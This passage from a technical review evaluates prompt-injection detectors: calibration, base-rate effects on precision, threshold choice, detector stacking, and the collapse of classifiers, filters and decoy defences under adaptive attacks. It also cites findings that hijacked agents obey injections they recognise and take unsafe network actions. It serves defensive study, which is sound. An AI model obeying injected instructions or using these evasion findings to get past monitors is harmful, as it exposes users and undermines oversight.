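| GPT-5.5 as judge | 0.897 | 0.221 | 0.163 | 17% | 0.06 |
| Jev | 0.871 | 0.541 | 0.440 | 65% | 0.16 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.757 | 0.821 | 0.817 | 93% | 0.01 |
| Prompt Guard 2, rescaled | 0.757 | 0.571 | 0.439 | 93% | 0.29 |

The last row uses temperature scaling, a standard repair. It converts a score to its log-odds z, divides by a number T fitted on labelled examples, and converts the result back:

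p_new = 1 / (1 + exp(−z/T))

With T = 4, a score of 0.01 becomes 0.24 and a score of 0.99 becomes 0.76. The texts stay in the same order and no score crosses 0.5, so the rescaled classifier missed the same 39,119 attacks, but with less extreme scores. The rescaling also depends on the examples used to fit it. When Lan and colleagues rescaled GPT-5.5's stated probabilities, the ECE rose from 0.221 to 0.269.

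These figures depend heavily on the mix of texts. Attacks made up 88% of the test, so a detector that gives low scores to most texts would look badly calibrated. A program that scored every text at 0.88 would have had an ECE of about zero and a Brier score of 0.10, better than any detector in the table. The comparison is unfair because no detector knew the share of attacks in advance. Lan and colleagues warn against applying the results to ordinary use.

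Developers' own figures can look far better. *Gate AI* (2026), a developer's evaluation of its own detector, reports an ECE of 0.0081. This fell to 0.0016 after isotonic regression, which replaces each score with the rate observed for similar scores while keeping the scores in order. The eBay results show that a figure like this guarantees little on someone else's data.

Higher accuracy also doesn't guarantee better calibration in guard models, which look for harmful content more generally. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average ECE, 0.0875, while Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, two of the most accurate models, had less reliable confidence scores. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested guard models on jailbreak attacks. Their ECE was generally higher when they judged users' prompts than when they judged a model's responses.

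### How confident the misses are

Biswas measured how confident detectors are when they miss an attack. He set the thresholds of ProtectAI's classifier and two sizes of Prompt Guard 2 so that each flagged 1% of a set of clean prompts, then tested them on other kinds of text without changing the thresholds. His "severity" measure is the average of 1 − p over the missed attacks, where p is the detector's estimated probability that the text is an attack. Severity was at least 0.99 in every test, while the share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%.

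That constancy is less surprising given the thresholds, which were 0.028, 0.021 and 0.004. Missed attacks score below the threshold by definition, so severity had to be at least 0.972 for the detector with the highest threshold and at least 0.996 for the one with the lowest. The eBay data are better evidence for the same conclusion, because the threshold there was 0.5. Missed attacks could have scored anywhere below that, but their average on Prompt Guard 2 was 0.01. A policy that sent emails scoring between 0.1 and 0.5 to a person would probably have missed most of them too.

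Biswas also shows how a standard calibration check, expected calibration error (ECE), can miss the problem. On scams and misinformation inserted into documents, the larger Prompt Guard 2 had an ECE of 0.062. But only 60 of the 838 texts contained attacks, so a program that scored every text at zero would have had an ECE of 0.072 while detecting no attacks. If one email in 1,000 contained an injection, the same program would have an ECE of 0.001.

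He therefore computes the error on attacks alone, which was 0.907 for the same detector. This is the average distance of the attacks' scores from 1, so the average attack scored only 0.09. It isn't really a measure of calibration, because the program that scored every email at 0.24 was perfectly calibrated but would have an error of 0.76 on attacks alone.

The text around an injection can change its score even when the injection itself stays the same. ProtectAI's classifier gave a set of harmlessly worded injections an average score of 0.523 on their own and 0.070 inside a document. Length didn't cause the drop, since an instruction scored 0.007 when surrounded by 600 characters of ordinary document text and 0.600 when surrounded by the same amount of neutral padding.

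### When attacks are rare

Test sets usually contain far more attacks than an inbox does. If π is the share of emails that contain injections,

precision = π · recall / (π · recall + (1 − π) · false positive rate)

Suppose 100,000 emails arrive, one in 1,000 contains an injection, and the detector catches 95% of the injections.

| False positive rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
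| 1% | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| 0.79% | 95 | 789 | 11% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 10 | 90% |

At a false positive rate of 1%, staff would open about ten false alarms for every real one. The 0.79% row is the upper limit that Rassul and Rashid give for AgentShield, based on 485 runs with no false alarms. Given that result, the detector's alarms could still be nearly always right or nearly always wrong. To show with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is low enough for 90% precision, they would need about 28,000 independent clean runs without a false alarm.

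The meaning of a score also depends on how rare injections are. Suppose a detector is perfectly calibrated on a test set in which half the emails are injected, and it gives a new email a score of 0.9. In the test set, the odds of an injection at that score were 9 to 1. If only one incoming email in 1,000 is injected, the odds fall to 9 to 999, or about a 0.9% chance.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examines eleven evaluations of detectors that read records of agents' tool calls. In the test sets that mixed attacks with normal cases, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the cases, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

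They then trained their own detectors, including a logistic regression with a respectable AUROC of 0.879. At its chosen threshold, the regression caught 77% of hijacked sessions and flagged 19% of the rest. Half the test sessions were hijacked, so its precision was about 80%. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for each hijacked session caught. If 0.1% were hijacked, precision would be 0.4%.

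The choice of clean sessions affected precision almost as much. At the 2% rate, Abbasi and colleagues calculated a precision of 11.7% if all the clean sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives, which are clean sessions that are easy to mistake for attacks.

### Choosing a threshold

A threshold of 0.5 has no special meaning unless the score is calibrated for the texts in question. Shire and Kim trained the same DeBERTa classifier five times, changing only the random starting point, and chose the threshold that maximized each version's F1. The five thresholds were 0.01, 0.108, 0.152, 0.444 and 0.904, so all but one of the versions would have flagged an email that scored 0.5. The versions were almost equally accurate, probably because most scores were so close to 0 or 1 that moving the threshold changed few verdicts.

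Extreme scores also limit how many false alarms a higher threshold can prevent. Shire and Kim collected 1,472 clean prompts that discuss security or contain other language common in attacks. One version of the classifier gave 32% of them a score of 0.9 or more, so they would be flagged even with a threshold of 0.9.

Researchers often report recall at a false positive rate of 1%. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) points out that picking the threshold on the same clean texts used in the test favours the detector, because a company has to pick the threshold before using the detector. For example, Biswas found that ProtectAI's classifier flagged 40% of clean documents at the same threshold where it flagged 1% of clean prompts.

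A fixed threshold can also fail even when the detector ranks texts well. Biswas's language model judge had an AUROC of 0.909 on injections that hijack the model's task, but missed 80% of them because their scores fell below a threshold chosen on other prompts. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) simulates an attack that moves every score by the same amount, which leaves the AUROC unchanged but changes which texts score above the threshold.

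This problem is easy to confuse with poor ranking among the highest-scoring texts. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) found that several detectors with high AUROC did badly under strict false positive limits, and it attributes this to calibration. But if the developer sets the threshold on the same kind of text, rescaling the scores can't help, because recall at a given false positive rate depends only on the order of the texts. In the eBay test, some clean texts outscored most attacks, so at a false positive rate of 1%, Jev caught only 12.5% of attacks and GPT-5.5 caught 8.4%.

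Sending uncertain cases to a reviewer avoids relying on a single threshold. Lan and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.5 as the reviewer and either Jev or Prompt Guard 2 making the first decision. To miss no more than 1% of attacks, each combination had to send the reviewer about 92% of all texts, and it still blocked 41% to 46% of the clean ones. The average time per text rose from 44 milliseconds with Prompt Guard 2 alone to 3.7 seconds with the reviewer. The reviewer was part of the problem because Lan and colleagues had set its threshold to avoid misses, and it flagged 98.6% of clean texts in the calibration data.

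### Combining several detectors

Tools with several detectors must combine their scores into one. prompt-shield takes the highest score and adds a bonus when other detectors also respond. With a bonus of 0.05, for example, scores of 0.68 and 0.66 would combine to 0.73 and exceed its usual threshold of 0.7, although neither score does alone.

The bonus makes sense if the second detector adds new evidence. Suppose two detectors each catch 95% of injections and flag 1% of clean emails, and one email in 1,000 is injected. One alarm multiplies the odds of an injection by 95, from 1 to 999 to 95 to 999, or a probability of about 9%. If the detectors make independent mistakes, a second alarm multiplies the odds by 95 again, and the probability rises to about 90%. If the second detector responds to exactly the same words as the first, the probability stays at about 9%, and the combined score counts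 the same evidence twice.

Detectors in the same package are rarely independent. The 187 attack phrases in prompt-shield come from the patterns in its own rules, so a familiar phrase can set off both a rule and the comparison against those phrases. In a run of 20 short attacks with the trained classifier switched off, four detectors responded 22 times, so some attacks must have set off more than one detector.

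Munirathinam acknowledges that the current rule ignores how reliable each detector is and counts related signals twice. He proposes a prediction market in which detectors bet on whether a text is an injection, with each bet weighted by the detector's past Brier score. In the usual form of such a market, a trader who moves the estimated probability from p to p′ earns an amount proportional to log(p′/p) if the event happens. A trader with no new information has no reason to move the estimate and earns nothing.

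This deals with reliability better than with double counting. Two near-copies with good records would both get large weights, unless each adjusted its bet for the other's before placing it. A single statistical model fitted to all the scores could show that the second copy adds little. Both methods need past scans with verified labels, which most users won't have. Munirathinam hasn't built the market yet, and plans to run it alongside the old rule for several weeks before letting it block anything.

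### Repeated scores just under the threshold

An attacker who can see whether his text gets through may send many versions and keep adjusting the wording. prompt-shield's optional tracker looks for this pattern. It counts a near miss when a score falls in a narrow band just under the threshold, and keeps a running average for each pair of source and detector:

m_t = λ · x_t + (1 − λ) · m_{t−1}

Here x_t is 1 for a near miss and 0 otherwise, and λ sets how quickly old results lose weight. With λ = 0.1, four near misses in a row raise the average from 0 to 0.34. Once the average exceeds a set level and the tracker has processed enough texts, it lowers the threshold for that source. The threshold returns to normal after a period without near misses.

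In Munirathinam's test, one source sent ten texts that each scored 0.65, below the threshold of 0.7, and all ten passed. The program blocked the eleventh, which scored only 0.63, because the tracker had lowered the threshold for that source. A text with the same score from another source passed.

The test confirms that the code works as designed, but not that real attackers leave such a trail, since an attacker can change accounts or addresses between attempts. The tracker also needs a detector with graded scores. If missed attacks score around 0.01, as they did on Prompt Guard 2, there are no near misses to count. The honeypot check can't produce any either, since it returns only 0.95 or 1.0. A colleague who often writes about security could also collect enough near misses to have an ordinary email blocked.

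### Whether an injection is present or has worked

Even a perfectly calibrated score needs a definition of what it predicts. It could be the probability that an email contains an injection or the probability that the assistant will obey one. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, separated these by testing five methods that read a model's internal signals:

- **PIShield** is a classifier trained to tell injected from clean prompts by the activations at the last token.
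- **J-Lens** translates activations into words the model might be about to express, and here looks for words connected with attacks.
- **Attention Tracker** measures how far the model's attention moves away from the user's task.
- **Role Confusion** measures how closely the model's internal representation of outside text resembles that of system instructions.
- **The exposure probe** is a classifier trained to tell, just before the model answers, whether it has met an injection.

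Two open models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, each received 2,000 attacks. Other model runs judged that 800 of Qwen's answers and 569 of Gemma's had followed the injection. The table shows the AUROC for distinguishing each group of attacks from the same 1,000 clean prompts.

| Method | Qwen, attack worked | Qwen, attack failed | Gemma, attack worked | Gemma, attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
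| J-Lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role Confusion | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

PIShield and J-Lens were better at detecting attacks that failed than attacks that worked. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant injection produces a strong signal but is also easy for the model to reject. Attention Tracker was much better at detecting attacks that worked, which fits its design, since a model has to use the injected text to obey it. PIShield could therefore give a higher score when the assistant ignores an injection and writes a good summary than when the injection hijacks it.

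The successful and failed attacks also differed in wording, so a method might respond to the wording rather than to whether the attack succeeded. The researchers had replaced some failed attacks with successful versions that included an extra sentence presenting the injected instruction as authoritative. These replacements made up 41% of the successful attacks on Gemma but only 7% on Qwen. All five methods showed the same tendency on both models, so the replacements can't easily explain the whole pattern. But the study covers only two models of similar size and one prompt layout.

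Qin and colleagues' results also suggest that a classifier can detect injections well without reliably predicting which ones will succeed. Their classifier for the presence of an injection separated injected from clean prompts perfectly, but its AUROC for predicting which attacks would succeed was only 0.707. Their classifier trained on attack success reached 0.953.

Scores based on text alone may not predict whether an injection will work. Biswas ran his indirect injections on two small Qwen models with no other defence, and a little over 40% of them worked. The injections that ProtectAI's classifier and the larger Prompt Guard 2 caught worked about as often (37% to 46%) as the ones they missed (38% to 44%). If a calibrated detector gives an email a score of 0.9, and 41% of injections work whatever their score, the chance of a hijack is about 37%.

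Someone clearing injections out of a shared mailbox needs a score for whether an injection is present, because text that fails against one model may work on another. A program that decides whether to let an assistant send money needs a score for whether the injection is affecting that assistant now. A model's recognition of an attack doesn't show whether the attack is affecting it. Gupta and Tembey cite an experiment on a smaller Qwen model in which the exposure probe flagged 634 injected turns. In 47% of those turns, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action.

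## Results on unfamiliar data and against adaptive attacks

A benchmark score measures how a detector performed on one collection of texts, most of them written before the detector existed. The detector may do worse on a different kind of text, for example when a company moves it from short emails to long wiki pages. It may also fail when an attacker with access to it revises a text until it passes. A detector that does well on unfamiliar data can still fail against such an attacker, because nobody wrote that data to fool it.

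### The same detector on different data

Munirathinam ran 26 of prompt-shield's detectors, with the trained classifier switched off, on several public collections. They caught 978 of 1,000 attacks from the email contest, 17 of 35 from AgentDojo and 1 of 60 from the deepset collection. He explains that the contest attacks were mostly direct orders to ignore earlier instructions, which the rules are designed to match, while the deepset attacks were mostly paraphrases. Anyone who had tested the rules only on the contest emails would have expected them to catch nearly every attack.

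prompt-shield's writing-style detector had an even sharper drop. It moves a 50-token window along a document in steps of 25 tokens and measures nine features of each window, such as average sentence length and the share of capital letters. It scales the nine measurements so that they add up to 1, which gives a profile P for one window and Q for the next. It then computes the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two profiles differ:

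JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P_i log(P_i / M_i) + ½ Σ Q_i log(Q_i / M_i), where M_i = (P_i + Q_i) / 2

Identical profiles have a divergence of 0. The detector raises an alarm if the largest divergence in the document is above a threshold. It does not classify texts under 100 tokens, because the measurements are too unstable.

Munirathinam first tested the detector on 80 synthetic documents, 30 of them injected, and reports an F1 of 1.000. He built that set knowing what the detector measures, and the injected commands, often in capitals, stood out from the calm business prose. He then tested it on 50 other business documents, 30 of which contained the style-matched injections from his small test of different attack types. The detector caught none of the 30 and flagged 2 of the 20 clean documents, for an F1 of 0.000.

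The two scores aren't quite comparable. The paper attributes the 1.000 to the writing-style detector alone, but its results table gives that score for the detector combined with 26 others, which had already reached 0.889 without it. The writing-style detector added the last six attacks, so it still went from catching at least six attacks to catching none.

The combined system did much better on the 50 held-out documents, again without the trained classifier. It caught 22 of the 30 injections and flagged 2 clean documents, for a recall of 0.733 and an F1 of 0.815. Munirathinam takes the gap between 0.000 and 0.815 as support for combining detectors. But the writing-style detector contributed nothing to the 22 detections, and the two clean documents it flagged by itself are presumably the combined system's two false alarms. Without it, the F1 would probably have been about 0.85. Both false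 alarms came from wiki pages, where a switch from a list to ordinary prose can look like a change of author.

With so few documents, the 95% intervals run from about 56% to 86% for recall and from 3% to 30% for the false positive rate. Even these ranges are too narrow, because the 30 injections came from only eight attack templates and a program also generated the documents from templates. The set also isn't a pure test of new data, because someone trying to evade this particular detector would imitate a document's style too.

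### Harmless text that uses attack words

New data can also cause false alarms. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a test set called NotInject from harmless sentences that contain words common in attacks. For example, a sentence might ask whether it is all right to ignore a code warning.

To choose the words, the researchers ranked vocabulary by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of harmless prompts, and kept words that ranked much higher among the attacks. GPT-4o-mini and three people with security experience removed words that had little to do with injections. GPT-4o-mini then used the remaining words to write sentences that people checked. The set has 339 sentences, divided equally into those containing one, two and three of the words.

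Li and Liu compared several detectors on this set, on ordinary clean prompts, and on real attacks. The false alarm rates here are 100% minus the published accuracy.

| Detector | NotInject sentences flagged | Ordinary clean prompts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 99% | 73% | 97% |
| deepset's classifier | 95% | 66% | 92% |
| Fmops | 94% | 65% | 94% |
| ProtectAI, version 2 | 43% | 14% | 49% |
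| GPT-4o as judge | 13% | 9% | 79% |
| InjecGuard | 13% | 14% | 77% |
| Lakera Guard | 12% | 9% | 53% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 5% | 28% |

The first three classifiers caught nearly every attack mainly because they flagged most of their inputs. NotInject contains no attacks, so a program that never raised an alarm would score 100%, and Llama Guard 3 came close to never raising one. Random guessing is therefore a poor baseline for ProtectAI's 57% accuracy on NotInject, which Li and Liu describe as close to random.

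InjecGuard is the NotInject researchers' own classifier. To reduce false alarms, they gave its first version every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, and noted which ones it mistook for attacks. GPT-4o-mini wrote 1,000 harmless sentences around those tokens, and the researchers retrained the classifier from scratch with these added. False alarms on NotInject fell from 36% to 13%, and the share of attacks caught rose slightly. However, GPT-4o-mini had also written NotInject's test sentences from the same prompt, so they weren't entirely unfamiliar to the retrained classifier.

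Newer guard models do better on this set. *Safety Reconstructed* gives false alarm rates for each group of sentences:

| Guard model | One attack word | Two attack words | Three attack words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | 1.8% | – | 10.6% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0.9% | 3.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% | – | 2.7% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each group has 113 sentences, so Granite's 10.6% is 12 of them. These models detect harmful content in general, so a low false-alarm rate doesn't show that they would catch an injection. Confidence scores wouldn't have identified the mistakes either, since Qwen3Guard's few false alarms had an average confidence of about 80%.

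prompt-shield's 26 detectors flagged 3 of the 339 sentences, or 0.9%. When Munirathinam added the detector that compares text with known attack phrases, the count rose to 13, or 3.8%. The same addition raised the catch on the deepset collection from 1 to 14 of 60 attacks. It tolerates synonyms, so a request to see the instructions for a chemistry demonstration can resemble an attempt to obtain the model's instructions.

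A classifier that does well on NotInject can still disrupt an agent's work. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested PIGuard (formerly InjecGuard) on AgentDojo. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of the benchmark's user tasks with no defence and 39% with PIGuard. It also completed 39% with ProtectAI's classifier, which had done far worse on NotInject. Tool outputs such as calendars and messages differ from the single sentences in NotInject, and one false alarm can ruin a task with many steps.

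### Eight defences and an attacker with full access

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defences, none of which uses a decoy. Three were detectors: ProtectAI's classifier, a language model asked for a yes or no, and a perplexity filter. Four changed the agent's input by warning the model about outside commands, marking off tool outputs, repeating the user's request or paraphrasing the outside text. The eighth retrained the agent's model to resist injections.

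The tests used 100 cases from InjecAgent and two agents, built on the small models Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. The attacker had full access to the agent and the defence, including their internals, and adapted the attacks to each defence. Every defence let through more than half of these attacks on each agent that used it. Without a defence, the original fixed attacks succeeded 56% of the time on Vicuna and 9% on Llama3. The Llama3 agent was therefore far more vulnerable to adaptive attacks with a defence than to fixed attacks without one.

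ProtectAI's classifier detected 61% of the original attacks, but only 1% of the adaptive ones with the Vicuna agent and 10% with the Llama3 agent. When Vicuna was asked for a yes or no answer, its detection rate fell from 34% on the original attacks to 0% on the adaptive ones. The perplexity filter flagged none of the original attacks. It caught 65% of a set of attacks optimised without regard to the filter, but 1% when the attacker took the filter into account.

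The paper also gives success rates for two defences against both kinds of optimised attack:

| Defence | Agent | Attack ignored the defence | Attack adapted to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Vicuna-7B | 24% | 76% |
| Perplexity filter | Llama3-8B | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing | Vicuna-7B | 53% | 79% |
| Paraphrasing | Llama3-8B | 8% | 54% |

These attacks could have been stronger, since they targeted only the agent's first action and were less successful at data thefts that needed a second one. However, attackers seldom have access to a commercial model's internals. Zhan and colleagues also tested each defence alone and acknowledge that several together might be stronger.

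### Twelve defences, two of them with decoys

Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. They ran eight of them on 80 pairings of a user task and an injected task from AgentDojo. A program attacked each pairing up to 800 times, using the results of earlier attempts to choose the next. Seven of the eight defences could be used with any model, and this table compares those seven with no defence. The fixed attack in the table is AgentDojo's standard one.

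| Defence | Fixed attack succeeded, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack succeeded, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack succeeded, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Repeating the user's request | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| ProtectAI's classifier | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| Model Armor (Google) | 28% | 90% | 56% |
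| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The eighth was Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections. The fixed attack succeeded against it 5% of the time and the adaptive attack 96%. StruQ, tested on a different benchmark, failed in every case. Of the two jailbreak defences, RPO failed 98% of the time and Circuit Breakers 100%.

DataSentinel and MELON are the two defenses that use decoys. Nasr and colleagues tested DataSentinel on only two tasks, sentiment analysis and spam detection, with each serving in turn as the injected task. Their attacks evaded the detector every time, and the application performed the injected task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no detector. Their method differed from the one Choudhary and colleagues used against known-answer detection, so the weakness doesn't depend on one particular wording.

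The attacking program did badly against DataSentinel at first, then improved suddenly after a few of its attacks partly succeeded. A developer who had stopped the test during the early rounds would have reported that the detector was robust.

MELON's results depended partly on what the attacker knew. On Llama-3.3-70B, 76% of the attacks succeeded when the attacking program knew nothing about the defence, and 95% succeeded when it had the paper and the code. The 76% is more worrying, because it means keeping the stand-in task secret would not have stopped most of the attacks. Zhu and colleagues had measured a success rate of 1.3% for fixed attacks on the same model.

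Part of that difference may not be due to adaptation. In the new test, even AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded 23% of the time against MELON on Llama. The agent also completed as many user tasks with MELON as without it, so MELON may seldom have intervened in this set-up.

MELON did force the attacker to make more attempts on some models. The median number of attempts before the first success rose from 58 to 110 on GPT-5 Mini and from 37 to 77 on Meta SecAlign, but only from 13 to 20 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It didn't rise on Llama. These medians exclude pairings in which the attacker never succeeded.

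Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants weren't told which defence they faced, if any. They produced 69 successful injections against MELON, all on the same pair of tasks. A smaller share of attempts succeeded with MELON than without it on five of six models. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning switched on, for example, 0.4% of attempts succeeded with MELON and 11.1% without it.

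The figures for other defences cast doubt on this encouraging result. With Prompt Guard 2 in place, participants succeeded more often on five of six models, and on Gemini 2.5 Flash their success rate rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. A classifier that only blocks text can't make an agent easier to hijack, so the increase must have come from chance or from who attempted which challenge. Either could also have produced the fall with MELON.

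Neither study covered canary words, planted credentials or fake tools. For fake tools, the main adaptive evidence is still AgentShield's hand-written prompts.

### Why results on fixed attacks don't carry over

A test on a fixed set gives an average over the texts in it, but an attacker needs only one text that passes. If a detector catches a share d of the texts that an attacker might try, and he tries N of them at random, then

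probability that at least one passes = 1 − d^N

With d = 99.9% and N = 800, this is 55%. The formula assumes independent attempts, and text that passes the detector must also work on the agent. But an attacker who learns from each failure needs far fewer attempts than one who guesses, as the medians above show.

Fixed sets also consist of attacks that once worked on some other model. AgentDojo's standard attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini with no defence, so even a defence that did nothing would have had a perfect record in that test. The adaptive attack succeeded 75% of the time on the same undefended model.

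Even a powerful attack algorithm doesn't test a defence adequately if it takes no account of that defence. Zhan and colleagues tried the attacks made for each defence on the others. For five of the defences, including the three strongest on Vicuna, the attack made for that defence did much better than any other. A developer who reports that a detector survived a well-known optimised attack may have used one that wasn't designed to evade that detector.

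Even a tailored automated attack can miss weaknesses that people find. On 29 challenges that both attempted, the search program succeeded in 69%, the best single participant in 75%, and the participants as a group in all 29. The comparison favours the participants, because hundreds of people could try each challenge while the program had one run. It still shows that passing an automated test doesn't prove a detector is robust.

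Adaptive tests, by contrast, tend to understate how well a detector would work in daily use. When Nasr and colleagues attacked the four text classifiers, their program received the detector's confidence score and verdict after every attempt. A stranger who emails an office assistant would normally see neither. A company can keep the scores private and limit repeated attempts, but these precautions do little for a detector that anyone can download, since an attacker can practise on his own copy and send only the text that passed. Many attackers, however, will send a familiar text without testing it, and Nasr and colleagues consider detectors useful against them.

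### Whether several signals are harder to evade

Munirathinam replies that an attacker can evade any one detector, but that evading several at once is harder if they measure different things. Write W for the set of texts that make the agent do the injected task, and A_i for the set that detector i lets through. The attacker needs a text that belongs to all of these sets:

x ∈ W ∩ A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ A_n

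Adding a detector can remove texts from this set but can't add any, so the reply is right that evasion doesn't get easier. How much harder it gets depends on how hard the remaining texts are to find. If three detectors each miss 20% of a fixed collection of attacks and their misses are independent, 0.8% of the attacks get past all three. That calculation doesn't apply to an attacker who chooses a text because it passes all three. Each extra detector can also add false alarms.

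Munirathinam ran two small tests. In the first, he wrote 20 attacks to test the detector that compares text with known phrases, then rewrote each one as an attacker who had read the detector's public word list might. Detection fell from 19 of 20 to 0 of 20. He tested only this detector on these attacks.

The second test used other attacks, adapted to the writing-style detector. That detector caught all 20 before they were adapted and none afterward. The full system caught all 20 adapted attacks, and 14 with the trained classifier switched off.

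The result shows that attacks adapted to one detector didn't also evade the others, which nobody had tried to evade. It doesn't show that the full system recovered from the first attack. The trained classifier flagged all 20 attacks by itself, so the other detectors added nothing to the total. An attacker who knew the system would adapt to the classifier as well, and other classifiers of this kind did badly against such attacks in both of the larger studies. The phrase detector also flagged 8 of the 20, but the first test had already shown how to evade it.

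Twenty attacks are enough to reveal a large failure but too few to establish a high success rate. The fall from 19 to 0 is far too large to be chance. At the 95% confidence level, however, catching 20 of 20 is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 84%, and catching 14 of 20 is consistent with a rate anywhere from 48% to 85%. Both ranges apply only to similar attacks. The test also included no clean texts, and the false positive rates from NotInject and the held-out documents are for a system without the trained classifier, so there is no matching false positive rate for the 20 of 20 result.

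Nasr and colleagues write that stacking detectors doesn't solve the problem and that their attacks worked even against several combined. They say they evaluated each defence in isolation, but they also ran Meta SecAlign behind the other defences, so their results include some pairs.

| Defences | Adaptive attack succeeded | Median attempts to first success |
|---|---|---|
| Meta SecAlign alone | 96% | 37 |
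| With Prompt Guard 2 | 95% | 53.5 |
| With ProtectAI's classifier | 94% | 61 |
| With MELON | 84% | 77 |
| With Model Armor | 82% | 70 |
| With PIGuard | 64% | 93 |

Adding a second defence nearly always slowed the attacker, and three of these five also stopped a noticeable share of the attacks. The benefit came mostly from the better detector rather than from having two defences. PIGuard with an ordinary Llama model, without Meta SecAlign's special training, held the attack success rate to 61%, slightly better than PIGuard with Meta SecAlign. These tests covered only two layers, whereas prompt-shield has dozens of detectors, and no published test has yet adapted attacks to all the parts of such a system at once.

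A signal that the attacker can't influence should help more than another reading of the attacker's text. In *NetInjectBench*, Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues (2026) tested such a check on agents that manage computer networks. Before the agent changes a network's configuration, a program looks for an approval in a separate record that outsiders can't edit, so a false claim of approval in an email or support ticket has no effect on it. The agents took unsafe actions in 82.5% of 240 attacks without protection and in none with the check, which still allowed all the approved changes.

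If the runs are independent, zero cases in 240 runs puts the true rate below 1.58% with 95% confidence. They probably aren't independent, because three models each faced the same 80 scenarios. The attacks were also fixed, though a cleverer text could not have altered the record. The check works only if the attacker cannot access that record, and it covers only the agent's actions, not the text it writes.
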